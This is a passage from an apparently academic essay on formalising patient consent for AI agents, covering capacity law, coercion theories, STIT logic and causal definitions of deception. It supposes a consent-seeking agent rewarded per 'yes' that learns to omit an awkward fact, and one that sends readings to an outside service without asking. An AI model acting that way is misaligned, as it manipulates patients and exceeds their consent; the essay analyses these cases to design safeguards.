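A rule against false statements doesn't stop an agent from being selective. Suppose the clinic's agent writes its own consent requests and its designers reward it for each yes. To apply *Complete*, the agent needs a model of how Ana chooses, and the same model predicts that she will refuse if the request mentions Northfield. The agent can send her ten true and relevant facts and leave out Northfield. Even without explicit weights, it could learn by trial and error that requests that don't mention Northfield succeed more often. It could also use the model to persuade her in other ways.

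Under Millum and Bromwich's account, an omission amounts to control only if the requester has reason to think the fact matters. A doctor can't exploit a fear of beards that she doesn't know about, but an agent that has read years of a patient's messages might be able to predict it. So the better an agent's model of Ana, the fewer of its omissions are innocent. It would be hard to check directly whether the agent has reason to think a fact matters if it has only learned a habit and stores no sentence like "Northfield matters to Ana".

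A regulator could instead compare many requests, as with cookie banners. Suppose an agent mentions Northfield to 90% of patients who don't mind the company and to 20% of those who do. The difference is hard to explain unless the agent is selecting facts by their effect. A designer could prevent this strategy by having someone else write the list *M* and letting the agent add facts but not remove them. The agent could still bury an awkward fact among fifty harmless ones, so the rule would also have to limit the length of the request.

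The agent may also be unable to disclose what it will do because it doesn't know yet. Many AI agents work out their next step only after seeing the result of the last one. On Monday at 09:00, the clinic's agent may have no plan to send Ana's readings to an outside service. On Tuesday, it finds that its own software can't read the file, so it sends the readings to an outside service for analysis.

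This case differs from Miguel's valid consent to an injection with an unknown risk, because he agreed to a particular injection and was ignorant only of its effects. Sending data to an outside service is a separate act that Ana and the clinic never communicated about, so it falls outside the overlap between their readings. Including "the agent may take other steps" in the form wouldn't help much, because Ana would still have no idea what those steps might be. The agent has to stop on Tuesday and ask her.

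It could also have tried to find out on Monday. Dr. Llewellyn's ignorance excuses her only because she isn't negligent, and an agent can often rehearse a task in simulation before it asks for consent. If a step occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a step occurs on average once in a thousand runs, the agent has a 63% chance of seeing it in a thousand runs and a 95% chance in three thousand. In its request to Ana, the agent could then list the steps it found. This works only for steps that the simulation can produce. If its designers omitted outside services, the agent will never see itself sending Ana's readings to one, however many runs it does.

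## How can it represent the capacity to decide?

A patient who is confused or heavily sedated can receive every material fact and still be unable to use any of them. She lacks capacity, so a world model has to represent both what information Ana has at 03:00 on Thursday and what she could do with it.

### One decision at one time

Laws on consent to treatment usually tie mental competence to a particular decision and time, though people often talk about it as a lasting trait. Under Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act, 1996*, a person may be capable of deciding about one treatment but not another, and their capacity to decide about the same treatment can come and go. Coventry City Council's guide to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the equivalent law in England, describes the Act as covering people who can't make a particular decision at a particular time because of illness, disability, drugs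 or alcohol.

The predicate therefore needs three arguments, Capable(*g*, *d*, *t*), for the person, the decision and the time. At 03:00 Ana may be able to decide whether to drink some juice but not whether to try new dosing software. By breakfast she can probably decide both. A single "has capacity" field in her patient file would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can't make a decision if she is unable to understand the relevant information (*U*), retain it (*R*), use or weigh it (*W*), or communicate her decision (*C*). She must also have an impairment of the mind or brain, which section 2 of the Act allows to be temporary. Roughly,

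$$\neg\mathsf{Capable}(g,d,t)\iff\mathsf{Impaired}(g,t)\land(\neg U\lor\neg R\lor\neg W\lor\neg C)$$

The formula leaves out the requirement that the impairment cause the inability. Someone with a brain injury who can't follow an explanation because it is in a language they don't speak doesn't lack capacity.

A programmer could easily get two other details wrong. Retaining the information for a short time is enough, so Ana's having forgotten the question by morning doesn't show that she was incapable when she answered it. And a person counts as able to understand if she can understand *an* explanation suited to her circumstances, for example in simple language or with pictures. In logic, that is a claim that some suitable explanation exists:

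$$U(g,d,t)\iff\exists e\;\mathsf{CanFollow}(g,e,d,t)$$

An agent that sends one dense paragraph and gets a muddled reply has tried only one value of *e*. The wording can also make it harder for the person to decide. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* warns that language models in medical consent add choices about whether and how to use them, which may themselves impede a patient's ability to decide.

### Four abilities

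Researchers often assess capacity with a model of four abilities. They overlap with the legal tests but don't match them exactly.

| Ability | What the person can do | English Act | Ontario Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the relevant information | Understand and retain it | Understand it |
| Appreciation | See how it applies to her own situation | Not listed separately | Appreciate the foreseeable consequences |
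| Reasoning | Compare the options | Use or weigh the information | Not listed separately |
| Expressing a choice | Make her decision known | Communicate it by any means | Not listed separately |

Appreciation is easy for software to miss. At 03:00 Ana might pass an on-screen quiz by correctly answering that extra insulin lowers blood sugar, without realising that her own is already dangerously low.

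*Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations* describes three ways to assess capacity to take part in research. An assessor can score each ability separately, as with the MacCAT-CR, or apply a cut-off to a rating scale, such as the ten-item UBACC. An expert can also make a yes-or-no judgment, with or without such tools.

### Age, presumption and score

The easiest encoding is a fixed attribute such as age, which a program can look up. But Cambridge Memorial Hospital (2023), in Ontario, tells patients that the province has no minimum age of consent to treatment. In England, under the Act, nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely from a person's age or appearance, although most of the Act's powers don't extend to people under 16. An age rule would accept Ana at 03:00, as Milosevic's rule about legal age would, and would also reject a 14-year-old who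 understands her treatment.

Another encoding starts from a presumption that evidence can defeat. The Ontario Act presumes that a person is capable, and others may rely on this unless they have reasonable grounds to believe otherwise. Logicians write such a rule as a default:

$$\frac{\mathsf{Person}(g)\;:\;\mathsf{Capable}(g,d,t)}{\mathsf{Capable}(g,d,t)}$$

The program concludes that a person *g* is capable of deciding unless something known contradicts it. A glucose reading of 45 mg/dL can remove that conclusion if the program also has a rule connecting low readings with confusion. This differs from ordinary logic, where learning a new fact never removes a conclusion.

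This encoding suits doctors better than software. A doctor who talks to a patient notices slurred speech without trying. The clinic's agent receives a tap on a screen and detects only what its designers have connected to it. If it never checks Ana's glucose before accepting her answer, it never has reasonable grounds to doubt her capacity, so it may go on presuming that she has it. The designers need to add a duty to check certain signals before the agent may rely on that presumption.

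The remaining encoding is a score that must reach a threshold. Adding up the abilities is a mistake, because strength in one then makes up for the absence of another. Suppose an assessor scores each of the four abilities from 0 to 10 and the pass mark is 28. Someone who scores 10, 10, 10 and 0 passes with 30, even if the zero is for reasoning. Under the English test, being unable to weigh the information is enough to fail. The formula should therefore use the lowest score:

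$$\mathsf{Capable}(g,d,t)\iff\min(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4)\ge\theta$$

This still leaves someone to choose θ.

### Should the threshold rise with risk?

In *Re T*, a 1992 case about refusing medical treatment, an English court held that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. Kim and Berens defend this idea in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, using a scale of abilities that runs from 0, for someone in a coma, to 100. Cases near the ends are obvious, and those in the middle are uncertain. A threshold that ignores risk must be at the midpoint, while a risk-sensitive one is lower for low-risk decisions and higher for high-risk ones.

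With a higher threshold for capacity, assessors wrongly trust fewer incapable people but wrongly overrule more capable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats both errors as serious moral failures, since the first leaves a vulnerable person unprotected and the second takes away a capable person's power to direct her own life. Defenders of a sliding threshold argue that the balance between the two errors should depend on what the patient could lose.

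The main objection is that someone could have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, imagines Joe, who needs a safe operation that could save his life, so accepting is low-risk and refusing is high-risk. If Joe's ability score is 60 and the thresholds are 50 for accepting and 70 for refusing, he meets only the threshold for accepting. Yet the philosopher Neil Manson points out that a rational decision requires understanding both the action and inaction, so either answer draws on the same information. The English Act fits his point, because it counts the foreseeable consequences of deciding "one way or another" as relevant information.

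Rob Lawlor replies that Joe's refusal changes only the level of ability he needs to count as competent, and that nobody thinks his abilities shrink when he refuses. He borrows an example from Ian Wilks, in which a mediocre acrobat is competent to walk a tightrope with a net below but not without one. Pugh thinks the analogy fails, because being good at tightrope walking includes not getting hurt, whereas people can autonomously choose to do dangerous things.

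The sliding threshold also means that, between 50 and 70, Joe's answer hardly affects what happens to him. If he says yes, the surgeon operates. If he says no, someone else decides in his interests and the surgeon probably operates anyway. It is therefore difficult to see how the surgeon could be acting on Joe's consent.

Pugh's alternative, following Thomas Douglas, separates having capacity from passing a test for it. The threshold for having capacity is the same whether the person consents or refuses, but a riskier decision calls for better evidence that the person has reached it. If Joe refuses, the hospital should examine him more carefully, and if he turns out to have capacity, his refusal stands. This seems the better encoding because his refusal can still prevent the operation.

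An engineer might try to derive the required evidence from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the person is capable, *H* the harm of following an incapable person's decision, and *O* the wrong of overruling a capable one. Following the decision has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)H<pO\iff p>\frac{H}{H+O}$$

If *H* is nine times *O*, the program's confidence must exceed 90%. Pugh rejects a "cost of error" view and holds that avoiding failures to respect autonomous choices takes priority over avoiding failures to protect people's interests. Weighing the two by a simple ratio doesn't preserve that priority. His own proposal concerns the quality of the evidence, which is different from a probability. A program could reach 80% confidence after one question or after an hour's interview, but only the interview would be a good basis for overriding or accepting a dangerous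 choice. In English proceedings, the Act requires courts to decide on the balance of probabilities whether someone lacks capacity, so the legal standard of proof doesn't rise with *H*.

*Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* proposes that practitioners ask directly who should have the authority to decide. Some tests of AI models already come close to this question. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compares three language models with a panel of physicians on 44 invented cases. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain is distressed but fully oriented and refuses help, and the models and physicians must say yes or no to the ambulance crew taking him to hospital. The drawback for a formal specification is that this answer mixes his abilities, the danger and the assessor's values, so a verifier can't check them separately.

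### Having an ability and using it

Capable adults often decide badly. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested whether ordinary people think consent is valid when given carelessly. In one story, Marvin agrees to elective surgery on his ankle. Depending on the version, he thinks the decision through, could do so but doesn't, or is completely unable to. Other participants read similar stories about sex or a police search of a home. The final sample was 364 participants, excluding those who failed attention checks.

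Their second experiment used more concrete failures, and 384 participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. Marvin acts on impulse, gives in to peer pressure, ignores available information or follows a superstition. The story states that surgery is the wrong choice for him.

| Average rating | Able, and decides carefully | Able, but doesn't | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid consent, first experiment | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
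| Right choice, first experiment | 5.05 | 4.19 | 3.47 |
| Valid consent, second experiment | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |

People thought the careless Marvin was less likely to have chosen well, but they didn't think his consent was less valid. In the first experiment, they rated it slightly more valid than the careful Marvin's. The researchers suspect they may have been resisting a hint in the story that carelessness undermines consent. In the second experiment, the small difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant.

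Lacking the ability lowered the ratings in both experiments, but the averages of 4.78 and 5.21 are still above the scale's midpoint of 4. On average, then, participants leaned towards treating an incapable person's yes as consent. If an engineer used lay judgments as the standard, the clinic's agent might be allowed to rely on Ana's answer at 03:00.

The distinction between ability and use agrees with the English and Ontario laws, which test what a person is *able* to do. But it makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a program observes only what Ana does. She might tap "yes" at noon without thinking because she is busy, and tap it at 03:00 without thinking because she can't think. The two taps look the same, although only the first can be valid.

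### How well can anyone assess capacity?

*Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* (2026) reports that there is no standardised procedure for assessing a patient's capacity to decide about medical treatment. The treating physician decides, and physicians can differ widely in what they count as capacity. With structured tools such as the MacCAT-CR, assessors cover the same abilities, but a clinician still has to turn the scores into a yes or no. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Assessing Legal Capacity* warns that poor assessments can take rights away from people capable of deciding for themselves.

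Language models have done fairly well on a related task. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on summaries of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. For each adult, the models had to choose either one of four legal grounds for guardianship or related protection, or no guardianship. The paper compared their choices with the recommendations of a board of three specialists.

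The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases. A program that always recommended full guardianship would have agreed in 65.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 across the models. About a month later, the models gave the same answers in 94% to 97% of cases, repeating many of their mistakes.

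They did worst on a milder measure for people who are elderly, disabled or seriously ill, matching the board in only about 30% of those 27 cases. They usually recommended full guardianship instead, which would take away more of a person's rights. This was partly because the milder measure depends on the person's own request, and the summaries didn't state whether the person had made one.

These results don't show that a model could judge Ana's capacity at 03:00. The models read findings from specialists' examinations, such as "impaired insight and judgment", and recommended a long-term legal status. The clinic's agent would have to gather the evidence itself and judge, within minutes, her capacity to make a single decision.

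### What a warning is worth

Even a good detector gives many false alarms when few people lack capacity. Suppose that 5% of the people who answer an agent's requests lack capacity, and that a detector flags 90% of those who lack it and passes 90% of those who have it. Out of 10,000 people:

| | Lack capacity | Have capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Passed | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |

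Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged people, or about 32%, lack capacity, compared with about 0.6% of those who pass. If the agent ignored the answers of everyone it flagged, it would overrule 950 capable people.

The same arithmetic limits how far the Turkish results apply to other groups. When a model's output was full guardianship, the board agreed 92% to 95% of the time, but the board had recommended it for almost two-thirds of the people in the study. The models' highest sensitivity was 94% and their highest specificity was 90%. If 5% of a group lacked capacity, a model with both of those rates would be right about only 33% of the people it flagged.

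A flag should therefore prompt a closer assessment, much as Pugh proposes for risky decisions. The agent could ask in simpler words, wait if waiting is safe, or call a nurse.

### Ana's answer at 03:00

The 5% figure doesn't apply to Ana. An agent with permission for ordinary dose changes mostly asks when something unusual has happened, and at 03:00 that is often low blood sugar. So its questions tend to reach patients when they are most likely to be confused. Suppose that 60% of patients with a reading as low as hers lack the capacity to decide about their dose. If she passes the same detector, the probability that she lacks capacity is

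$$\frac{0.6\times0.1}{0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.9}=\frac{0.06}{0.42}\approx14\%$$

A pass is now wrong for one person in seven, up from about one in 170. Two independent passes would reduce this to about one in 50, but repeating the question isn't an independent test, because if Ana taps "yes" out of habit while confused, she will probably do it again.

Say the agent proposes to cut her insulin by 30% until morning, well beyond the 10% change she allowed. If it can't rely on her yes, it has no consent for the larger cut, but leaving the dose alone could also hurt her. The Ontario Act lets a health practitioner treat her without consent if she is incapable and the practitioner believes that there is an emergency and that waiting for consent would prolong her suffering or put her at risk of serious bodily harm. The practitioner must promptly record these opinions. The treatment may continue only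 as long as it reasonably takes to find someone who can decide for her, and if she regains capacity, her own decision governs.

These rules depend on the opinion of a health practitioner, generally a member of a regulated profession. An engineer therefore can't satisfy them just by substituting a detector's output for that opinion. To get the opinion, the agent would have to wake the doctor on call. As with an unconscious patient, the log should cite the emergency rather than Ana's yes as the reason for acting.

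### Advance instructions

Ana could avoid much of this trouble on Monday by telling the clinic, "If my glucose drops below 60 at night, cut my insulin by up to half until it recovers, whatever I say at the time." The consent predicate represents this as an ordinary consent with a condition in its scope. The program has to establish her capacity on Monday, when she is well and has time to ask questions, so that on Thursday it only has to check whether her glucose reading is below 60.

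Ontario law can accommodate such an arrangement, because a plan of treatment can cover health problems that a patient is likely to develop. While capable, a patient can also express wishes in writing, orally or in any other way, to guide whoever later decides for her. A practitioner may not give emergency treatment if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she expressed a wish to refuse it in those circumstances while she was capable and at least 16 years old. Later wishes replace earlier ones only if she was capable when she expressed them, so a remark she makes at 03:00 when she is too confused to be capable doesn't cancel a clear wish she expressed on Monday while capable.

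The hard part is encoding whether a wish applies to the current circumstances. Suppose Ana once wrote "never cut my insulin by more than a fifth" because her old pump responded slowly, but her new pump responds at once. A program that matches words will still apply the sentence, while someone who knows why she wrote it might not.

### Substitute decision-makers

If there is time to ask someone else, the Ontario Act ranks the people who may decide:

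1. a guardian with authority over the treatment
2. an attorney for personal care, whom the patient appointed herself
3. a representative appointed by a tribunal
4. a spouse or partner
5. a child or parent
6. a parent who has only a right of access
7. a brother or sister
8. any other relative

The highest-ranked person who is capable, available, willing and legally allowed to act makes the decision. Substitutes other than the patient's parents must also be at least 16. If people of equal rank disagree, or nobody qualifies, a public official called the Public Guardian and Trustee decides.

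This is close to an algorithm, but it requires the substitute to be capable with respect to the treatment, which brings back the problem of assessing capacity that it was supposed to solve. If the agent wakes Ana's husband at 03:10 and he has been drinking, it has to assess his capacity from a tap on a screen.

He must also follow any applicable wish that he knows Ana expressed while she was capable and at least 16. Otherwise he must act in her best interests, taking account of her values and beliefs, the likely benefits and harms, and whether a less intrusive treatment would work as well. English law has comparable arrangements. Age UK's *One Minute Guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists advance decisions, lasting powers of attorney and court-appointed deputies, and states that decisions for people who lack capacity must be in their best interests.

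The consent predicate cannot represent any of this, because its giver, *g*, is both the person who agrees and the person whose claim the agreement waives. A substitute's consent needs separate arguments for these two people and for the source of the substitute's authority. If the program enters Ana as the giver, her record will show her husband's decision as her own.

A clinic might prefer to use a language model to predict what Ana would have said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that such models will reliably predict which treatments patients will be glad to have had. The prediction could help Ana's husband work out what she values, but software isn't on Ontario's list of substitutes. If he can't be reached and the agent acts on the prediction alone, nobody has consented to the cut.

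## How can it represent coercion and manipulation?

When Ana agreed on Monday to share her readings, she was well and had time to think. Even if she also understood the research, her insurer's warning may have made her consent invalid. To find out, a program needs a test for whether somebody coerced or manipulated her into agreeing.

### Nozick's conditions

Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, in which the coercer arranges a person's situation so that she must act in a certain way to avoid harm. If someone grabs Ana's hand and presses her finger on the button, she hasn't performed a consent act. Volitional coercion is harder to detect because Ana presses the button herself.

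Most modern work on it starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his account into six conditions. Applied to Ana, the insurer coerces her into sharing if and only if:

1. The insurer aims to keep her from refusing.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim indicates that if she refuses, the insurer will bring about a consequence that makes refusing less desirable to her than agreeing.
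4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She doesn't refuse.
6. Part of her reason for not refusing is to make that consequence less likely.

Some philosophers reject condition 5 because a robber whose victim fights back has still used a coercive technique. This dispute hardly matters for consent, since a program has consent to check only if the person gave in. Condition 6 is a bigger problem because it depends on why the person agreed. Suppose two patients receive the same letter. One agrees because of the premium, while the other ignores the letter and agrees because she wants to help research. The insurer has coerced at most the first patient, but the two patients' consent records are identical.

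Condition 3 also fits ordinary offers. A travel agent who gives holidays only to people who pay makes not paying less attractive. As the encyclopedia points out, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or a pharmaceutical company. To tell a threat from an offer, we have to compare the proposal with a *baseline*, the situation the person would be in without it.

### Comparing option sets

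Ana has two options, *a* (agree) and *r* (refuse). Let $V_1$ be the value of an option to her when the insurer makes its proposal and $V_0$ its value at the baseline. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\textit{Threat}&\iff V_1(r)<V_0(r)\\ \textit{Offer}&\iff V_1(r)\ge V_0(r)\;\land\;V_1(a)>V_0(a)\end{aligned}$$

A robber's demand is a threat because it makes keeping one's wallet worse than it was before. People who don't buy from a travel agent are left as they were, so his proposal is an offer.

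Suppose Ana now pays €200 a month, and the insurer writes that she will still pay €200 if she shares her readings but €260 if she doesn't.

| | She agrees | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| With the proposal | €200 | €260 |
| Baseline 1: her premium would have stayed the same | €200 | €200 |
| Baseline 2: it would have risen anyway | €260 | €260 |

Under the first baseline, the letter is a threat because refusing costs her €60 more. Under the second, it is an offer because refusing costs the same as before and agreeing saves her €60. The formula works with either baseline, because the engineer has to supply $V_0$.

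### Which baseline?

One could set $V_0$ by predicting what would normally happen, but an example from Nozick shows why this is dangerous. A slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. Compared with an ordinary day this is an offer, yet the slave plainly acts under a threat. An insurer could exploit the same weakness by announcing in January that all diabetic customers will pay €260, then writing to them in March promising €60 off if they share their readings. A program that learns what is normal from past announcements would classify the March letter as an offer.

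When the expected course of events differs from the morally required one, Nozick himself uses whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required one, in which nobody beats him. Michael Gorr would follow the recipient's preferences in every case, but this makes coercion far too common. Most people would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off customers who don't pay would count as coercing them.

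Harry Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what remains when the proposer's contribution is removed. According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, he objected that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer. Subtraction works well for the slave, since without the owner there would be no beatings. For Ana, the answer depends on what the engineer removes. Without the insurer she has no insurance, so even a policy at €260 may be an improvement. If the engineer removes only the data condition, the insurer might charge everyone €230, in which case the letter is a threat because refusing now costs €30 more.

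Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, sets the baseline by what the recipient is owed. His test has two parts. A proposal is a threat if it would make her worse off than she ought to be, which often means that it would violate her rights. It coerces her if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. For a coercer *q* and a giver *g*,

$$\mathsf{Coerces}(q,g,a)\iff V_1(r)<V_{\textit{owed}}(r)\;\land\;\neg\mathsf{Reasonable}(g,r)$$

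The first part turns the dispute about Ana's baseline into a legal or moral one. The letter is a threat if she has a right to a premium that doesn't depend on sharing her readings, and an offer if the insurer may charge what it likes. An engineer already needs a list of people's claims to work out whose consent an agent requires, and that list would now have to include Ana's claims against her insurer as well as those against the clinic.

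Critics object that a police officer who legitimately shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is still coercing someone. This isn't a serious problem for a test of consent. Kiener reports that people who define coercion without referring to morality often admit that they can't directly explain when it invalidates consent, and may need a value judgment to do so.

Blackmail is a more awkward case. Suppose someone threatens to report a man's crimes unless he joins a clinical trial. The man has no right not to be reported, but many theorists consider the pressure illegitimate because the report has nothing to do with the trial. Ana's letter might be similar, because even if the insurer is allowed to charge her €260, it might not be entitled to make the price depend on her helping a research project. The GDPR's rule about services that demand consent to unnecessary data use reflects a similar worry.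 So the engineer also needs a list of which consequences may not be tied to which requests.

Wertheimer's second part excludes threats that are wrong but minor. In one of Kiener's examples, a threat to break someone's windows may be too weak to invalidate her consent to a medical procedure. Serena Olsaretti would use an objective list of needs to decide which options are unacceptable, and such a list is easier to program. If paying another €60 a month would leave a patient unable to buy food, refusing is an unacceptable option. Joel Feinberg instead uses the person's own view of how bad the consequences are. On his account, the threat of a pat on the back can coerce someone who is terrified of being patted, and an extremely tempting offer can also be coercive.

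The test of acceptable alternatives isn't enough without the baseline. A patient who will die without surgery has no acceptable alternative to it, but the surgeon who offers it isn't coercing her. Wertheimer's combination of the two seems the best of these for consent, because under it both a desperate patient and a patient facing a trivial threat can give valid consent. A program can apply it only after someone has decided what people are owed and what they can reasonably put up with.

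### Pressure from a third party

The insurer makes the threat, but the clinic receives the consent. Nozick's conditions don't mention a receiver, so the program should look for coercion by anyone:

$$\mathsf{Free}(g,a)\;\rightarrow\;\neg\exists q\;\mathsf{Coerces}(q,g,a)$$

Suppose a gunman forces a patient to sign a consent form and the surgeon doesn't know about the threat. If the surgeon operated, she would plausibly be blameless but would still wrong the patient, like the doctor in Bolinger's case of the unsigned form.

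If extended to coercion, Bolinger's convention would support the opposite conclusion, because the surgeon has no evidence against the signature. The choice affects what the clinic has to find out. If only known threats count, its agent can ignore insurers until a patient mentions one. If every threat counts, the agent should at least ask Ana whether anything will happen to her if she refuses.

Her answer might reveal pressure that involves no proposal. Kiener describes a debate about whether family expectations can coerce someone into donating a kidney to a relative. If the relatives never said anything, the formula has nothing to compare.

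### Poverty and unequal power

Suppose a man joins a paid drug trial because he can't otherwise afford food. The trial adds an option and takes none away, so the formula classifies the payment as an offer. Almost all theorists agree that coercion must come from a person or group, not from circumstances alone.

Sometimes, though, the person making the offer also created the circumstances. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) disputes Nozick's view that employers, because they act within their rights, don't coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation. In Zimmerman's best-known case, an employer offers a destitute person on an island work for very low pay while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because she could do better on the mainland if the employer didn't interfere. If the employer had no part in stranding her, the offer may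 be exploitative but isn't coercive. A program that applied this test would need information about how she came to be on the island.

Joan McGregor thinks it doesn't matter how the imbalance arose. Roughly, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on the stronger, and the stronger can influence whether something terrible happens to the weaker and takes advantage of this. On her view, the island offer can be coercive even if the employer arrived yesterday.

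Stone (2020), in *Normative Uncertainty, Normative Powers, and Limits on Freedom of Contract*, asks whether uncoerced agreements bind when the distribution of wealth is unjust. She imagines moral superbeings who know every relevant fact and everything that reason requires. Consent would make no difference among them, because they would already know whether an act was right. She concludes that real people need consent to settle their uncertainty about what reason and justice require. An agreement made against a background of injustice can therefore bind, but only if it is a reasonable way to settle that uncertainty.

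Stone's condition is much harder to program than a search for threats, because it depends on the terms of the agreement and on a theory of justice. But she thinks injustice probably affects every transaction at least slightly, so a cruder rule that rejected every affected consent would reject nearly all consents. It would also stop the man in the drug trial from earning money for food, without giving him any other way to get it.

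Unequal power can matter even when nobody tries to use it. Prison inmates may feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks, and Kiener reports that some scholars count this as coercion. Ana may fear that the clinic will give her worse care if she refuses to help its research partners. If the engineer fills in $V_1$ with what the clinic will actually do, the model leaves out her fear. Nozick's fourth condition suggests using her beliefs instead, since a robber can coerce people with a toy gun. The clinic can reduce the fear by hiding her answer from the staff who treat her, and a program can check that it has done so.

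### Influence in STIT logic

STIT, the logic of seeing to it that something happens, can represent the insurer's effect on Ana's choice. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) starts with two people choosing in turn from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second person likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. If the first person eats the apple, the second will choose the banana. She chooses freely, but the first person has determined her choice by changing what was available.

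The obvious formula for this is that the insurer *i* sees to it that Ana, *g*, deliberately shares her readings. Write *s* for "Ana shares her readings" and X for "at the next moment":

$$[i\;\mathsf{stit}]\,\mathsf{X}\,[g\;\mathsf{dstit}]\,s$$

This can never be true. If the insurer guarantees that she will share, then by the next moment sharing is inevitable. But the operator $\mathsf{dstit}$, for deliberate action, requires that she could still have failed to share. Lorini and Sartor solve the problem by marking some of each person's choices as rational, meaning that they fit her preferences. They then define influence as

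$$[i\;\mathsf{infl}\;g]\,s:=[i\;\mathsf{stit}]\,\mathsf{X}\,[g\;\mathsf{rdstit}]\,s$$

The operator $\mathsf{rdstit}$ adds the condition that if Ana chooses rationally, she deliberately shares. She can still refuse, but only by acting against her own preferences.

They also define *strong* influence, which requires that she might not have made that choice if the insurer had acted differently. The insurer influences both patients who received the same letter, but strongly influences only the one who wouldn't otherwise have shared.

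The logic can represent the third party as well. The insurer influences Ana to influence the clinic to send the readings, and one influence operator can go inside another. But the same formula describes a threat, a discount and a bribe. Lorini and Sartor suggest adding deontic logic to distinguish permissible influence from impermissible influence. Using the directed duties from earlier, an engineer could write

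$$[i\;\mathsf{sinfl}\;g]\,s\;\land\;\mathsf{O}_{i\to g}\neg\mathsf{Penalise}_i$$

where $\mathsf{sinfl}$ is strong influence and the second part means that the insurer owes it to Ana not to penalise a refusal. This is Wertheimer's baseline in another notation, and someone still has to decide whether the duty exists. It also omits his second part, so a penalty of one euro would count if it was enough to change her mind.

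Influence in this logic is all or nothing. If the letter raises the probability that Ana agrees from 40% to 90%, but refusing would still fit her preferences, the logic doesn't count this as influence. The logic also takes the set of rational choices as given rather than deriving it from what she wants. At 03:00, when she may not choose rationally, the formula places no limit on what she does. Automatic checking is also difficult because reasoning in standard STIT is hard, as *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* notes.

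### Deception and manipulation in causal models

A deceiver can leave every option as it was and change only what the person believes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in structural causal games. These are diagrams of chance events, decisions and utilities, with arrows for causal influence. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition φ if

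1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* has a false belief about φ, and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

The underlying definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour, so an engineer can apply them to an AI system without first deciding whether it has a mind.

Suppose the clinic's agent tries to get Ana's consent by telling her that Northfield has nothing to do with her insurer. If she believes this, the agent has deceived her. If the agent instead doesn't mention Northfield and she never thinks of the company, she has no false belief and condition 2 fails.

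Taken literally, the conditions are also too broad, because they don't require *S* to cause the false belief. Suppose Ana has read in a newspaper that the study will produce a cure within a year. An agent that knows this is false, but persuades her by talking about something else, would count as deceiving her about the cure. The agent may well have a duty to correct her, but failing to do so is different from deceiving her.

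Manipulation covers more than deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes it along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A causal influence diagram, which shows how a system's decisions affect its goals, can reveal an incentive. Roughly, the agent has one if a path of arrows runs from its message through Ana's beliefs to its reward.

Intent is harder to establish. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent based on the designers, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. Using foreseeable effects is helpful for the clinic because its agent may have learned to apply pressure without anyone planning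 it.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation, since a guilt trip can be obvious to its target. If the agent writes "thousands of sick children are waiting for your answer", Ana may see what it is doing and still feel unable to refuse.

All these accounts need facts about Ana that her consent record doesn't contain.

| Account | What the modeller must know about Ana |
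|---|---|
| Nozick | What she expects the insurer to do, and whether that is part of her reason for agreeing |
| Wertheimer | What the insurer owes her, and whether she could reasonably refuse |
| Feinberg | How bad each consequence seems to her |
| Lorini and Sartor | Which available choices fit her preferences |
| Causal definition of deception | What she believes and how her decision depends on it |
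| Four axes of manipulation | Whether she notices the influence and whether it harms her |

### How persuasive are AI systems?

An AI system may not need threats or lies to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

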